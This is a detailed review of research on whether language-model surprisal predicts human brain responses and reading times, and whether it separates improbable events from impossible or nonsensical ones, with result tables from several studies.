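The best evidence that surprisal can predict the N400 comes from *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov and colleagues, 2024). Fifty people read 125 sentence beginnings, each with four possible endings. "It's hard to admit when one is" could end in "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". When other people completed the sentences, about half gave the first kind of ending, and few or none gave the rest. Raters found the first three kinds plausible and the fourth implausible. The surprisals came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

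| Predictor added to the regression | Improvement in fit to the N400 (χ²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 surprisal | 126.6 |
| People's plausibility ratings | 114.5 |
| Relatedness to the sentence (fastText) | 49.1 |
| Cloze probability | 31.6 |
| Relatedness to the sentence (GloVe) | 30.6 |

*FastText and GloVe represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists.*

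Surprisal fitted best, and adding plausibility ratings (χ² = 1.9) or relatedness (χ² = 0.4) to a regression that already included it did not significantly improve the fit. Cloze probability did much worse, probably because it is zero for every implausible ending, while GPT-3's surprisal still differs between them. GPT-3's surprisal also correlated with people's ratings of implausibility at 0.85.

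The fit was weakest for endings like "incorrect". People's N400 to these was almost as small as that to the expected word, "wrong", but GPT-3's surprisal implied a larger response. Adding a measure of similarity to the expected word improved the fit slightly, though not significantly after correction for multiple tests.

This experiment doesn't show whether surprisal separates impossible events from improbable ones, because its implausible endings were not sorted into the two kinds. It also didn't vary plausibility and relatedness independently. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* cites other experiments in which surprisal was less accurate, predicting too large an N400 for some materials and too small a one for others.

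### Axes, menus and tourists

Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, reanalysed three German experiments designed to separate relatedness from expectation. They used LeoLM, a German model with 13 billion parameters, and two versions of the smaller GerPT-2, with 876 million and 176 million parameters. For each model, they predicted the voltage at every moment from surprisal alone and compared the predicted brain waves with the recorded ones.

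In the first experiment, 40 people read about a man who either sharpened or ate an axe. A clause about stacking wood or watching a movie separated the verb from "axe". Readers' N400 to "axe" was larger after "ate" than after "sharpened", and larger after the movie clause than after the wood clause. Their P600 depended only on the verb. Surprisal responded to both the verb and the clause, so the two larger models matched the N400 fairly well. But the same sensitivity led them to predict a small effect of the movie clause on the P600, which readers did not show.

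The second experiment had 26 readers. In the ordinary version, John entered the restaurant and before long opened the menu. In the two odd versions, he left the restaurant or entered an apartment instead. Both changes make the menu unlikely but break no law of nature. Leaving the restaurant did not change the N400 to "menu", while entering the apartment increased it. Both changes increased the P600, although the increase for the apartment appeared only after researchers corrected for the overlapping N400.

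LeoLM gave "menu" a higher surprisal after John left the restaurant than after he entered it, and so predicted an N400 effect that did not occur. The smallest model gave the word nearly the same surprisal in both cases. This matched the N400 result, but only because changing "entered" to "left" barely affected the model's predictions. No model adequately reproduced the P600.

In the third experiment, 30 people read a passage that mentioned a tourist several times. They then read that someone dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The repetition removed any N400 effect, but the P600 increased from "dismissed" to "weighed" and again to "signed". The surprisal of "tourist" was higher after "weighed" and "signed" than after "dismissed", but it hardly differed between the first two. In LeoLM, average surprisal was highest after "weighed", although weighing a tourist is merely odd and signing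 one is a selectional violation. One possible reason is that readers strongly expected another noun after "weighed". If the model also gave that noun most of the probability, little would have been left for "tourist".

Surprisal still predicted the average response to a statistically significant degree in every test but one, even though it missed some of the differences between conditions and underestimated others. A significant overall fit is therefore weak evidence that surprisal and the brain respond to the same things. Fits to ordinary text are even weaker evidence, because the expected word there is usually also related to the topic.

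### Why one number cannot fit both responses

The menu sentences show why a better model would not solve the problem. If the N400 and P600 are both linear in surprisal, the N400 results require "menu" to have the same surprisal whether John has entered the restaurant or left it, while the P600 results require it to have a higher surprisal after he has left. No single set of surprisals can meet both requirements. Two curves that flatten at different surprisals could fit these averages, but effort would then no longer grow in proportion to surprisal.

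Krieger and colleagues propose to keep the theory by linking it to the P600. On their account, the N400 reflects how easily a reader retrieves a word's meaning, which is easier in a related context. The P600 reflects the work of fitting that meaning into the sentence, and therefore tracks "true surprisal", which is based on the expectations of a reader who uses everything they know. *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* (Brouwer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021) had already presented a model with separate layers for retrieval and integration, which produces separate estimates of the N400 and P600. Krieger and colleagues suggest looking for a similar division in language models, with earlier layers matching the N400 and later ones the P600.

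They also expect better language models to depend less on relatedness and to fit the P600 more closely. LeoLM's results give some support for this, but such a model would fit the N400 worse in experiments like the one with the menu. Even a perfect fit to the P600 would not provide a marker of impossibility, because opening a menu after leaving a restaurant is possible and still increases the P600.

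### Who served whom

Surprisal can also match the N400 in being insensitive to reversed roles, as in "which waitress the customer served" instead of "which customer the waitress served". Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, measured how much such reversals raised the verb's surprisal in seven models. Three were versions of GPT-2, and four were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which also use the words that follow the verb.

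One study compared 120 role swaps with 120 sentences in which a different noun made the verb implausible, such as an author who had hired "readers" instead of an "illustrator". Replacing the noun affects readers' N400 immediately. The models resembled readers here, since replacing the noun raised surprisal more than swapping the roles did, and swapping the roles had no effect in the smallest GPT-2.

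Model surprisal no longer resembled the N400 on 96 sentences from Kim and Osterhout's experiment, such as one in which a meal was "devouring" instead of "devoured". Lee and colleagues treat this as another role error to which the N400 is insensitive, although later replications have made that insensitivity less certain. In every model, surprisal increased far more for these sentences than in either of the other conditions.

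This may be because "devoured" and "devouring" are different words, whereas the other comparisons keep the verb the same. The models may have learned which form usually follows "meal was", and Lee and colleagues also suspect that the models relied on cues from particular words. The models could instead be responding to impossibility, since a meal cannot devour anything but a customer can serve a waitress, but the explanation based on word forms is simpler. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* also found that surprisal predicted brain responses to who does what only when combined with a preference for interpreting nouns as agents.

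### The apple that Megan did not eat

Merely mentioning a word can make a later false statement less surprising. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested ten models that had learned Dutch on short stories originally written for eye-tracking experiments. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple. The next morning she "again" eats an apple, although she hasn't eaten one before. Readers still get through such endings more easily if the story has mentioned an apple, an effect called a coherence illusion.

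All ten models showed the same effect. The surprisal of "apple" was lowest when Megan had eaten an apple earlier, higher when the story mentioned an apple that she did not eat, and highest when the story had mentioned only pears. Takmaz and colleagues compared two of the models with the eye-tracking data and found that surprisal predicted even the length of the first fixation on the critical words.

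These results support using surprisal to predict reading, but they weaken the case for using it to check facts. The sentence about Megan's second apple is possible but false, like most fabrications, and its falsity did raise surprisal. But surprisal fell again when the story mentioned the apple, even though the only mention was that she had not eaten it.

### The model who ran from reporters

People also use plausibility to decide what an ambiguous sentence means. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested this with Turkish sentences such as "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong." Either person could have run away, but a fashion model is more likely to flee reporters than a bodyguard. The main noun in this example is "bodyguard". Plausibility favoured the main noun in half of the 40 sentences and the other noun in the rest.

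Eighty-six Turkish speakers answered a question about who had done what. For each language model, Karakaş compared the average log probability per token of two continuations, one for each interpretation. The table shows how often people chose the main noun and how often the models gave its continuation the higher average.

| | Plausibility favours the main noun | Plausibility favours the other noun | Shift (percentage points) |
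|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 70% | 90% | −20 |

Each model was tested on only 20 sentences of each type, or 10 for Qwen3, and no shift in the direction of their preferences was statistically significant. Qwen3's reversal was significant when Karakaş analysed the size of its preferences instead of just their direction (p = 0.03). Its preference for the main noun was about 8 bits per token stronger when the other noun was more plausible, though the margin of error was wide.

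The models' probabilities did not follow plausibility as people's choices did. The models may still have had the relevant knowledge, since nobody asked them the question that people answered. Karakaş also left out the strongest models for Turkish, so the result may not apply to current systems. Both interpretations of these sentences are possible, so the experiment compares likely events with unlikely ones, not with impossible ones.

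### When better models fit worse

Researchers long assumed that better language models would also be better models of readers. Readers learn from experience what people write, so their expectations should roughly match a well-trained model's predictions. *Strong Prediction* reports that this assumption has generally held for the N400.

For reading times, by contrast, Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that larger models gave a better fit only up to a point, after which the fit became worse. They and their colleagues later found the same decline in four model families and four sets of reading data. A likely reason, according to Krieger and colleagues, is that large models predict rare words too well and so underestimate how long people spend on them. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports the best fit from models that resemble n-gram models, which predict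 each word from counts of short word sequences.

Surprisal also underestimates how difficult readers find complicated grammar, as Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*. A model that predicts text almost perfectly may therefore be a poor stand-in for a human reader.

### Which probabilities count?

A supporter of surprisal theory can always respond to a bad fit by saying the researchers used the wrong language model. Cotterell argues that this makes the theory empty, because some language model fits any given pattern of difficulty exactly.

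The proof works backwards from difficulty to probability. Suppose only three words can come next, with difficulties 1, 2 and 3. Their probabilities are set in proportion to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 after scaling to sum to one. Their surprisals are then about 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits, which differ from the difficulties only by a constant. If the hardest word had been the easiest, the same method would have produced a different language model that fitted just as well. For whole texts, the proof also needs a mild condition, which is met if the difficulty of ending a sentence has an upper limit.

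Cotterell compares this to saying that the fittest survive and then defining the fittest as those that survive. Psychologists avoided the problem in practice by assuming that the right model was the one that best matched written text. That assumption was testable, and Cotterell thinks the reading-time results have refuted it. They may not have if the relevant text is everyday conversation rather than the web pages on which most models train. Cotterell suggests choosing the model on other grounds, such as experimental evidence of how much of a sentence people remember.

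Cotterell considers two replies. The first is that readers predict as well as their limited memory and attention allow, which would explain why a perfect predictor fits them badly. Cotterell accepts this only if researchers specify the limits in advance, since otherwise they could invent a new limit for every failure. The second is that no theory can be tested on its own. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration is also untestable until someone specifies the forces. But physicists fix their force laws first and then test them on new cases. Psycholinguists have sometimes done the reverse, as when Yoshida and colleagues trained a model on the reading times that surprisal had failed to predict.

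In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object that researchers treat language models as interchangeable. They compared three models with people's completions of 3,085 sentences. GPT-2 and Pythia, another small model, produced very similar final probabilities (correlation 0.92) but arrived at them differently from layer to layer. Cotterell replies that every theory of what the mind computes must be tested with some particular model, so the objection would rule out all such tests. The layer-by-layer differences are a weak argument against a theory that concerns only the final probabilities. The menu experiment is better evidence that models aren't interchangeable, since two German models gave different predictions for the same sentences.

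The models also agreed less well with people on improbable completions than on probable ones, perhaps partly because few people gave each improbable answer. This result bears more directly on impossible events, because impossible and improbable words both fall in the low-probability range, where human completions offer the least guidance about which model is right.

Some tests of surprisal are still informative despite Cotterell's proof. If a study names its language model beforehand, its prediction can turn out wrong, as Krieger and colleagues' did. The proof also covers only one measure of difficulty at a time. For Paczynski and Kuperberg's sentences about who strummed the bass, a language model built to fit the N400 would have to make the gravedigger more surprising than the guitarist, while one built to fit the late positivity would have to make them equally surprising. The N400 may have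 hidden a positivity for the gravedigger, as it did for the menu in the apartment. But if the two responses are independent, no language model can produce one set of surprisals that fits both.

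## Does surprisal rise from probable to impossible events?

Even if surprisal predicts readers' brain responses poorly, it could serve as a rough scale of possibility if it is low for ordinary events, higher for unusual ones and higher still for impossible ones. The two main tests used short descriptions of events with no surrounding story. In one, language models nearly always gave a selectional violation a lower probability than its sensible counterpart. In the other, average surprisal rose at each step from probable events to improbable ones, then to physically impossible ones, and then to selectional violations. But the scores of individual sentences overlap so much that no single value separates impossible events from merely unlikely ones.

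### Laptops and nannies

Kauf and colleagues tested five models released between 2018 and 2023, the largest being MPT with 30 billion parameters. They used 1,215 minimal pairs, counting active and passive versions separately. Most came from a main set of 391 sentences in which somebody does something to a person or a thing. They made the second version of each sentence by swapping the two nouns, so both versions contained the same words.

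In 128 of these pairs, one noun was living and the other lifeless. Swapping the nouns in "The teacher bought the laptop" gives "The laptop bought the teacher". Most swaps of this type produced a selectional violation. In another 129 pairs, both nouns were living. "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny", which is unlikely but could happen. The remaining 134 pairs were controls in which the event was plausible either way, whether a cheerleader kisses a quarterback or the reverse.

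A model passed a pair if it scored the plausible version higher. BERT and RoBERTa also use later words, so the researchers scored them by hiding each token in turn and adding up the log probabilities the model assigned to the hidden tokens. They also asked people to rate each sentence's plausibility from 1 to 7, and checked whether the plausible version had the higher average rating.

| | Plausible sentence against selectional violation | Likely sentence against unlikely one |
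|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| Average of the five models | 96% | 78% |

*Active sentences from the main set. Guessing would give 50%.*

The human scores are somewhat inflated. Each sentence had at least 18 ratings, and averaging them cancels out individual errors. Kauf and colleagues also excluded raters who did not rate the sensible sentences at least one point higher than the swapped ones in pairs like the laptop example, so the perfect score on those pairs is partly a result of that exclusion.

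These results don't show whether the models can tell impossible events from unlikely ones, because both columns compare a plausible sentence with an impossible or unlikely one. No pair compared an impossible event, such as a laptop buying a teacher, with an unlikely one, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. A model could give the boy sentence a lower probability than the laptop sentence and still score 100% in both columns.

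Kauf and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison with a regression across all the sentences, controlling for sentence length and word frequency. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' scores were on average 0.07 lower for unlikely sentences than for likely ones, and another 0.13 lower for impossible sentences. People's ratings fell several times as much, by 0.38 from likely to unlikely sentences and by another 0.37 from unlikely to impossible ones.

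### Is impossibility what makes the difference?

Models might do better on the laptop pairs for reasons unrelated to impossibility. Those pairs mix a living noun with a lifeless one, which may make it easier to work out who did what. People also found the nanny pairs harder. Their ratings of the two versions differed by 0.38 for the nanny type and 0.78 for the laptop type, on the same scale.

Kauf and colleagues tested these explanations with two more sets of sentences. One contained 395 pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", in which a living agent acts on a lifeless thing and neither event is impossible. The models averaged 89% and people averaged 99%. The models had reached 96% on selectional violations, so a mixture of living and lifeless nouns is not enough to explain that higher score.

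The other set had 38 pairs such as "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reversal. Both nouns refer to living things, but people's ratings differed by 0.76, almost as much as for the laptop pairs. The models averaged 85% accuracy. So models made more mistakes about unlikely events than about selectional violations, even where people saw an obvious difference. This amounts to only about six errors per model, so the result needs support from a larger set.

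Selectional violations may be easy to detect because patterns of word use in text reflect them so clearly. Kauf and colleagues tested a much simpler program that scores how well a noun suits its role, using word associations from grammatically analysed text. It got 90% of the laptop pairs right but did no better than guessing on the nanny pairs. Among seven left-to-right models, even the smallest did well on selectional violations, while accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with model size. Later models may well have narrowed the gap, so the 78% applies to the models of that period and is not a limit on surprisal in general.

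Some of the errors were also reasonable. Most models failed on 19 pairs in the main set, and for four of those pairs, people's average ratings also went against the intended answer, as with an orderly assisting a dentist. Other errors are harder to excuse, such as four of the five models giving "The trainee taught the craftsman" a higher probability than the reverse. Only one of the 19 pairs combined an animate noun with an inanimate one, and its supposedly implausible version, "The fedora adorned the milliner", describes the ordinary event of a person wearing a hat.

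### Four endings for one beginning

Kauf and colleagues suggested that later work should cover impossible events that meet the verb's requirements, such as a woman giving birth to her mother. Hu and colleagues did something similar, comparing improbable and impossible events together. They wrote 70 phrase beginnings with four endings each, such as a cake baked inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh.

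Before any models were tested, 149 people labelled phrases as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense (a plain word for selectional violations), to check whether people recognise the four categories. They first read definitions and completed eight practice trials. Another 50 people rated how likely someone was to do what each phrase described, on a slider from 0 ("extremely unlikely") to 100 ("extremely likely").

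| Intended category | People who chose the intended label | Other common labels | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | probable 36%, impossible 7% | 45.6 |
| Physically impossible | 63% | nonsense 24%, improbable 12% | 5.0 |
| Selectional violation | 83% | impossible 16% | 4.2 |

People mostly agreed on whether improbable and physically impossible events could happen. They called 91% of the improbable events either probable or improbable, and 87% of the physically impossible ones either impossible or nonsense. Agreement on these two middle categories looks poor mainly because people disagreed about how unusual a possible event was and whether an impossible one made sense.

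An earlier version of the study, published in 2024 with 30 beginnings, also measured how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Could someone bake a cake using an oven?" The final analysis covered 247 people. They took longest on improbable events, less time on physically impossible ones and even less on selectional violations. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke's German readers showed a similar pattern.

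### Average surprisal rises at every step

Hu and colleagues used five models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama-3, a family of open models from Meta. They averaged the surprisal per token over each ending and added a full stop, because some odd phrases become sensible if they continue. For example, "wash their hair with applause" makes sense if the next words are "playing on a speaker".

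In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable endings to improbable ones, then to physically impossible ones, then to selectional violations. It was highest for ungrammatical endings such as "chilling a drink using at", which the researchers included as a check. The 2024 version reports the same order in two other models, apparently using surprisal summed over tokens instead of averaged, so the order does not seem to depend on that choice.

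Word frequency alone could produce this order, since rarer words tend to have higher surprisal and people write "oven" more often than "airfryer". Hu and colleagues could not control for frequency by using every ending in every category, because no phrase about baking makes "a sigh" a sensible place to bake. Instead, they counted how often each ending occurs in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens and included the counts in a regression. All the steps between categories remained after this adjustment. The endings of the selectional violations were more common than the others, which should have lowered their surprisal.

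They also scored the phrases with a program that has no neural network. It finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the same collection and counts which words follow it there. This program did not reliably separate any of the four categories from its neighbour. The models must therefore have learned something more general than which exact phrases occur, though they could still be using looser associations between words.

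The four endings share a beginning, so the study also allows a direct comparison of their surprisals, which the laptop and nanny pairs did not. The table shows how often the less possible of two endings had the higher surprisal.

| Comparison | GPT-2, 124 million | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Llama-3, 8 billion | Llama-3, 70 billion | Phrase counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable above probable | 77% | 81% | 87% | 80% | 54% |
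| Physically impossible above improbable | 71% | 76% | 81% | 80% | 46% |
| Selectional violation above physically impossible | 83% | 81% | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| Selectional violation above improbable | 91% | 94% | 91% | 94% | 60% |

When the choice was between an improbable event and a physically impossible one, the largest model was right for 56 of the 70 beginnings, which is well above chance but far from reliable. Some of the 14 errors may come from doubtful labels, because people often disagreed with the intended ones. The model with 70 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion, although a gain of a few percentage points would be hard to detect with only 70 beginnings.

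Selectional violations were easier than physical impossibilities to tell from improbable events, with scores of 91% to 94%. This fits the high scores on the laptop pairs. Averaging the two kinds of impossibility would therefore hide how much harder the physical kind is. None of these phrases was written to mislead a model, but Michaelov and colleagues found that models can do worse than chance when the impossible word suits the topic.

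The 2024 version also included events that depend on magic, such as baking a cake using superpowers. Their surprisal was higher than that of ordinary physical impossibilities and did not differ reliably from that of selectional violations. Yet people called these phrases impossible 74% of the time and nonsense only 21%. People understood what the phrases described, but the high surprisal did not reflect that.

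### The hardest distinction comes last

Hu and colleagues also traced how the order develops, using OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved during training. They scored the phrases with ten copies, the earliest trained on 2 billion tokens and the latest on 2 trillion. Surprisal first distinguished ungrammatical endings from the rest. It then separated improbable endings from probable ones, and selectional violations from physically impossible endings. The distinction between improbable and physically impossible endings emerged last, so for part of its training the model gave similar surprisals to the airfryer and the freezer.

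A plausible explanation is that these distinctions require different amounts of detail. To find "a sigh" surprising after "baking a cake inside", a model has to learn only that a physical object usually follows such phrases, and many sentences about other objects support this. To separate freezers from airfryers, which are both physical objects found in kitchens, a model must learn what each one does to food. Hu and colleagues tested only one model in this way, so the sequence could differ in others.

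They point out a similar pattern in children. Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible?*, asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether various extraordinary events could occur in real life. Children of every age agreed with adults that impossible events could not happen, but they often said the same of events that adults considered merely improbable. The 4- to 6-year-olds mostly denied that anyone could keep a pet zebra or drink onion juice, and the 8-year-olds still accepted such events much less often than adults did. *Denying the possible*, a review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), describes many experiments that have since repeated the finding, including some with children in China and Iran.

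Shtulman and Carey propose that children try to imagine circumstances in which the event would occur, fail, and take the failure as proof that there are none. This explanation cannot be complete, because children also deny that people can break rules that the children themselves break, such as the rule against lying. Goulding and colleagues conclude that no theory yet explains the denials conclusively.

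However, children do have some grasp of the distinction. When preschoolers see an improbable event and an impossible one and are asked which is possible, they choose the improbable one. They also accept that someone could draw the only red marble from a bag with ten blue ones. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, found signs of the distinction in even younger children, without asking them about possibility.

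Stahl and Feigenson had 335 two- and three-year-olds put a coin into a machine full of visible toys and receive a toy that the experimenter called a "blick". Toys of that type made up half of the machine's contents for some children (even odds), between 2.5% and 10% for others (improbable), and none for the rest (impossible). The children then had to pick out the blick from three objects. They succeeded 60% of the time after the impossible event, 42% after an improbable one and 41% when the odds had been even. Stahl and Feigenson argue that impossible events help children learn because they need an explanation. If learning had depended on a continuous scale of surprise, it should have improved as the toy became rarer, but it did not.

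The comparison with language models therefore holds for only part of what children do. A child looking into the machine can see every possible outcome, whereas a child thinking about onion juice must recall the possibilities from memory. A model given the phrase "baking a cake inside" is in the same position as the second child. Even in that case, the errors differ in kind, because the children answered a direct question incorrectly, while OLMo only assigned similar probabilities to two phrases.

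Based on the training result, Hu and colleagues predict that children will learn to separate impossible events from nonsensical ones before they learn to separate improbable events from impossible ones. Psychologists have hardly tested this.

### People reach a floor and surprisal keeps rising

Across all phrases, surprisal agreed fairly well with people's likelihood ratings. The strength of the correlation rose from 0.60 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.68 in both Llama-3 models, compared with 0.22 for phrase counts. But the size of each step shows that the agreement came mostly from the upper part of the scale.

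| Step | Fall in people's average rating | Rise in surprisal, Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Probable to improbable | 46.6 | 1.16 |
| Improbable to physically impossible | 40.6 | 1.40 |
| Physically impossible to selectional violation | 0.8 | 1.30 |

*Surprisal is per token, after allowing for how common each ending is.*

Surprisal rises by about the same amount at each of the three steps between categories. People's ratings drop steeply at the first two steps and then level off, and Hu and colleagues found no statistical difference between the ratings of the two lowest categories. People rated nearly all the phrases in those two categories close to zero, but surprisal varies widely from phrase to phrase.

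This is partly due to the logarithm, which spreads out probabilities that are all practically zero. If ratings followed probability itself, they would flatten out while surprisal kept rising. A curve of this shape could fit the four averages, but it would fit individual phrases poorly. For one beginning in five, the improbable ending had higher surprisal than the impossible one, while people on average rated improbable events about 40 points above impossible ones.

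The slider may also have hidden differences that people perceive. In *Making Sense of Nonsense*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked people to rank 15 events by likelihood instead of rating them one by one. One group ranked physically impossible events and another ranked selectional violations. Among the physical impossibilities, "lifting a box using foam" ranked as the most likely (it might be possible with a stiff enough foam), baking a cake inside a freezer was in the middle, and "taking a vacation to the sun" was last. When the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average rankings correlated at 0.91 for physically impossible events and 0.79 for selectional violations. The correlation was only 0.16 for phrases made of invented words, so the agreement did not simply come from the task.

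People ranked nonsensical phrases as less likely the further the noun was from the kind of thing the phrase required. A shirt can't be surprised by a news article, but it is at least a physical object. An inch isn't one, so it is even further from the kind of thing that can apply for a job. Ratings of how well the phrases worked as metaphors were unrelated to the ranking, so people weren't ranking them by metaphor quality.

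So people do recognise degrees of impossibility, and the variation in surprisal among impossible phrases could reflect them. It could equally reflect wording. We can't tell which, because none of these ranking experiments compared people's rankings with a model's. Each group also ranked only one category, so we don't know whether people consider a selectional violation less likely than a physical impossibility or just a different kind of failure.

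Hu and colleagues argue that people can't be sorting events by applying simple cut-offs to perceived likelihood, because they label the two lowest categories differently but rate them as equally likely. However, people could still be using cut-offs if the slider missed a small difference in likelihood. The model results show that a graded quantity can at least put the two categories in order on average, without a separate check for nonsense.

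### Why the averages give no cut-off

Using surprisal to detect impossible phrases requires a threshold above which a phrase counts as impossible. Even if impossible phrases have higher surprisal on average than unlikely ones, there may be no threshold that separates the two groups well. In the following example, the phrases come from the 2024 study and the surprisals are invented.

| Beginning | Probable | Improbable | Physically impossible |
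|---|---|---|---|
| Washing your hair with | shampoo: 1 | detergent: 3 | air: 5 |
| Baking a cake using | an oven: 3 | an airfryer: 6 | a refrigerator: 8 |
| Average | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Surprisal rises from probable to impossible events both on average and within each row, so this imaginary model would pass every paired test. But any cut-off low enough to flag hair washed with air as impossible would also flag the cake in the airfryer, which is merely unlikely. Endings for cakes are more surprising in general than those for hair, so a single threshold cannot separate the impossible from the unlikely across both topics.

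In real models, surprisal also does not always rise within a row. For Llama-3 70B, the average step from improbable to physically impossible was 1.40. If the logarithms are natural ones, each token of an impossible ending was typically about a quarter as probable as a token of an improbable one. But the step varied from one beginning to the next, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.7, judging by the standard error that Hu and colleagues report. With that much variation, the step will be negative about a fifth of the time, which matches the 14 errors in 70. The average is still highly statistically significant, because 70 items are enough to establish that it is above zero, but that significance is a poor guide to any one phrase.

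The results from Kauf and colleagues show that models distinguish plausible from implausible sentences much less well when the sentences don't share a beginning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores for plausible sentences and selectional violations differed by only 0.19, and those for likely and unlikely events by only 0.06, with heavily overlapping distributions. People's ratings on the same scale differed by 0.78 and 0.38, respectively, and their distributions hardly overlapped.

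A model's score depended more on which words a sentence contained than on who did what to whom. Across the pairs, the correlation between the scores of the plausible and implausible versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of sentence. A sentence that scored well compared with others usually still scored well after its nouns were swapped. For people, the correlation was slightly negative.

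Replacing words with synonyms changed the models' scores even when the event stayed much the same. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" describe nearly the same purchase, and people's ratings of such pairs correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56. Changing a sentence from active to passive affected the scores much less, with correlations of at least 0.79. A cut-off that classifies the teacher sentence correctly could therefore misclassify the instructor sentence.

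Kauf and colleagues conclude that the raw probability of a description cannot substitute for the plausibility of the event. Comparing closely matched pairs is more reliable, but the largest Llama-3 model still misplaced about one in five physically impossible events. The output probabilities themselves may be part of the problem, since Lepori and colleagues found that models' hidden states separate the same categories more clearly.

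## What happens when the impossible word fits the topic better?

An airfryer fits a sentence about baking better than a sigh does, so a model could assign the sigh higher surprisal just because it is off topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov and colleagues set topic against possibility by pairing a possible but off-topic word with an impossible but on-topic one. Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and on average about two-thirds of the time.

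### Five endings for one sentence

The English sentences come from *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension*, by Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland, who wrote them for a brain-response experiment modelled on the one with the drummer and the coffin. One sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five versions.

| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
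|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

Patients and guests rarely discover cures, but either could. Medications and stamps cannot discover anything, so the sentences with those subjects are selectional violations. The design has no typical impossible event because an impossible event cannot be typical.

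The Mandarin sentences, from a study by Chow and Phillips, change the verb instead of the noun. For example, a top student solves a math problem (typical), hangs it up (possible but unrelated), baffles it (impossible but related) or restrains it (impossible and unrelated).

A model passes if it gives a higher total probability to the possible version of a sentence than to the impossible one, or to the more typical version when both are possible. Each sentence ends with a full stop, as in the study by Hu and colleagues. According to the paper, each English comparison has 154 pairs and each Mandarin one has 57, but the published percentages fit 155 and 58 better. The paper reports testing 35 base models, but its appendix lists 40, which range from 135 million to 14 billion parameters and include models from the Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

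### Below chance in both languages

The table gives the English results for all 40 models, using the words from the example to stand for each type.

| Correct choice | Alternative | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99% | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | guest | 98% | 93.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 93% | 85.8–98.1% |
| doctor | patient | 83% | 70.3–90.3% |
| patient | stamp | 95% | 87.1–98.7% |
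| guest | stamp | 78% | 68.4–84.5% |
| patient | medication | 75% | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | medication | 32% | 16.8–42.6% |

The models did well when the correct answer was the typical one, but a related alternative always lowered their scores. They did worst when the possible word was unrelated and the impossible word was related. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had the lowest score, choosing the possible word (such as "guest" over "medication") in only about 26 pairs.

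The 25 models trained on Mandarin averaged 34% on the equivalent comparison, such as the unlikely "hanging up a problem" versus the impossible "baffling a problem". Their scores ranged from 22.4% to 50%. Even when neither word was related to the topic, as in "hanging up a problem" versus "restraining a problem", they averaged only 55%, so they barely distinguished unlikely events from impossible ones.

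The last four English rows show the effect of relatedness. When both words were related or both were unrelated, the models were right about three times in four (odds of roughly 3 to 1). The odds rose to about 21 to 1 when only the possible word was related, and fell to about 1 to 2 when only the impossible word was. Relatedness therefore raised or lowered the odds by a factor of between six and seven, more than enough to cancel the possible word's 3-to-1 advantage.

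This suggests a milder conclusion than the paper's claim that models may rely on typicality and relatedness "rather than actual world knowledge". In English, at least, the models' probabilities carried some information about possibility, since otherwise the matched comparisons would have come out near 50%, but that information was weaker than the effect of the topic. It may be only a tendency to assign higher probability to a living agent after "discovered by the", though that tendency is most of what a model needs for this kind of impossibility.

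### Common words also have an advantage

Words of different types may differ in more than relatedness, so Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression to the English results to predict whether a model would get a given pair right. The regression included the relatedness, typicality and frequency of both words, and allowed accuracy to vary between models and between sentences. They measured typicality with people's plausibility ratings and relatedness with Latent Semantic Analysis, an older method that scores words as similar if they occur in similar documents.

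| Property | Improvement in fit from the possible word (χ²) | Improvement in fit from the impossible word (χ²) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 394 | 303 |
| Relatedness | 176 | 198 |
| Typicality | 129 | 127 |

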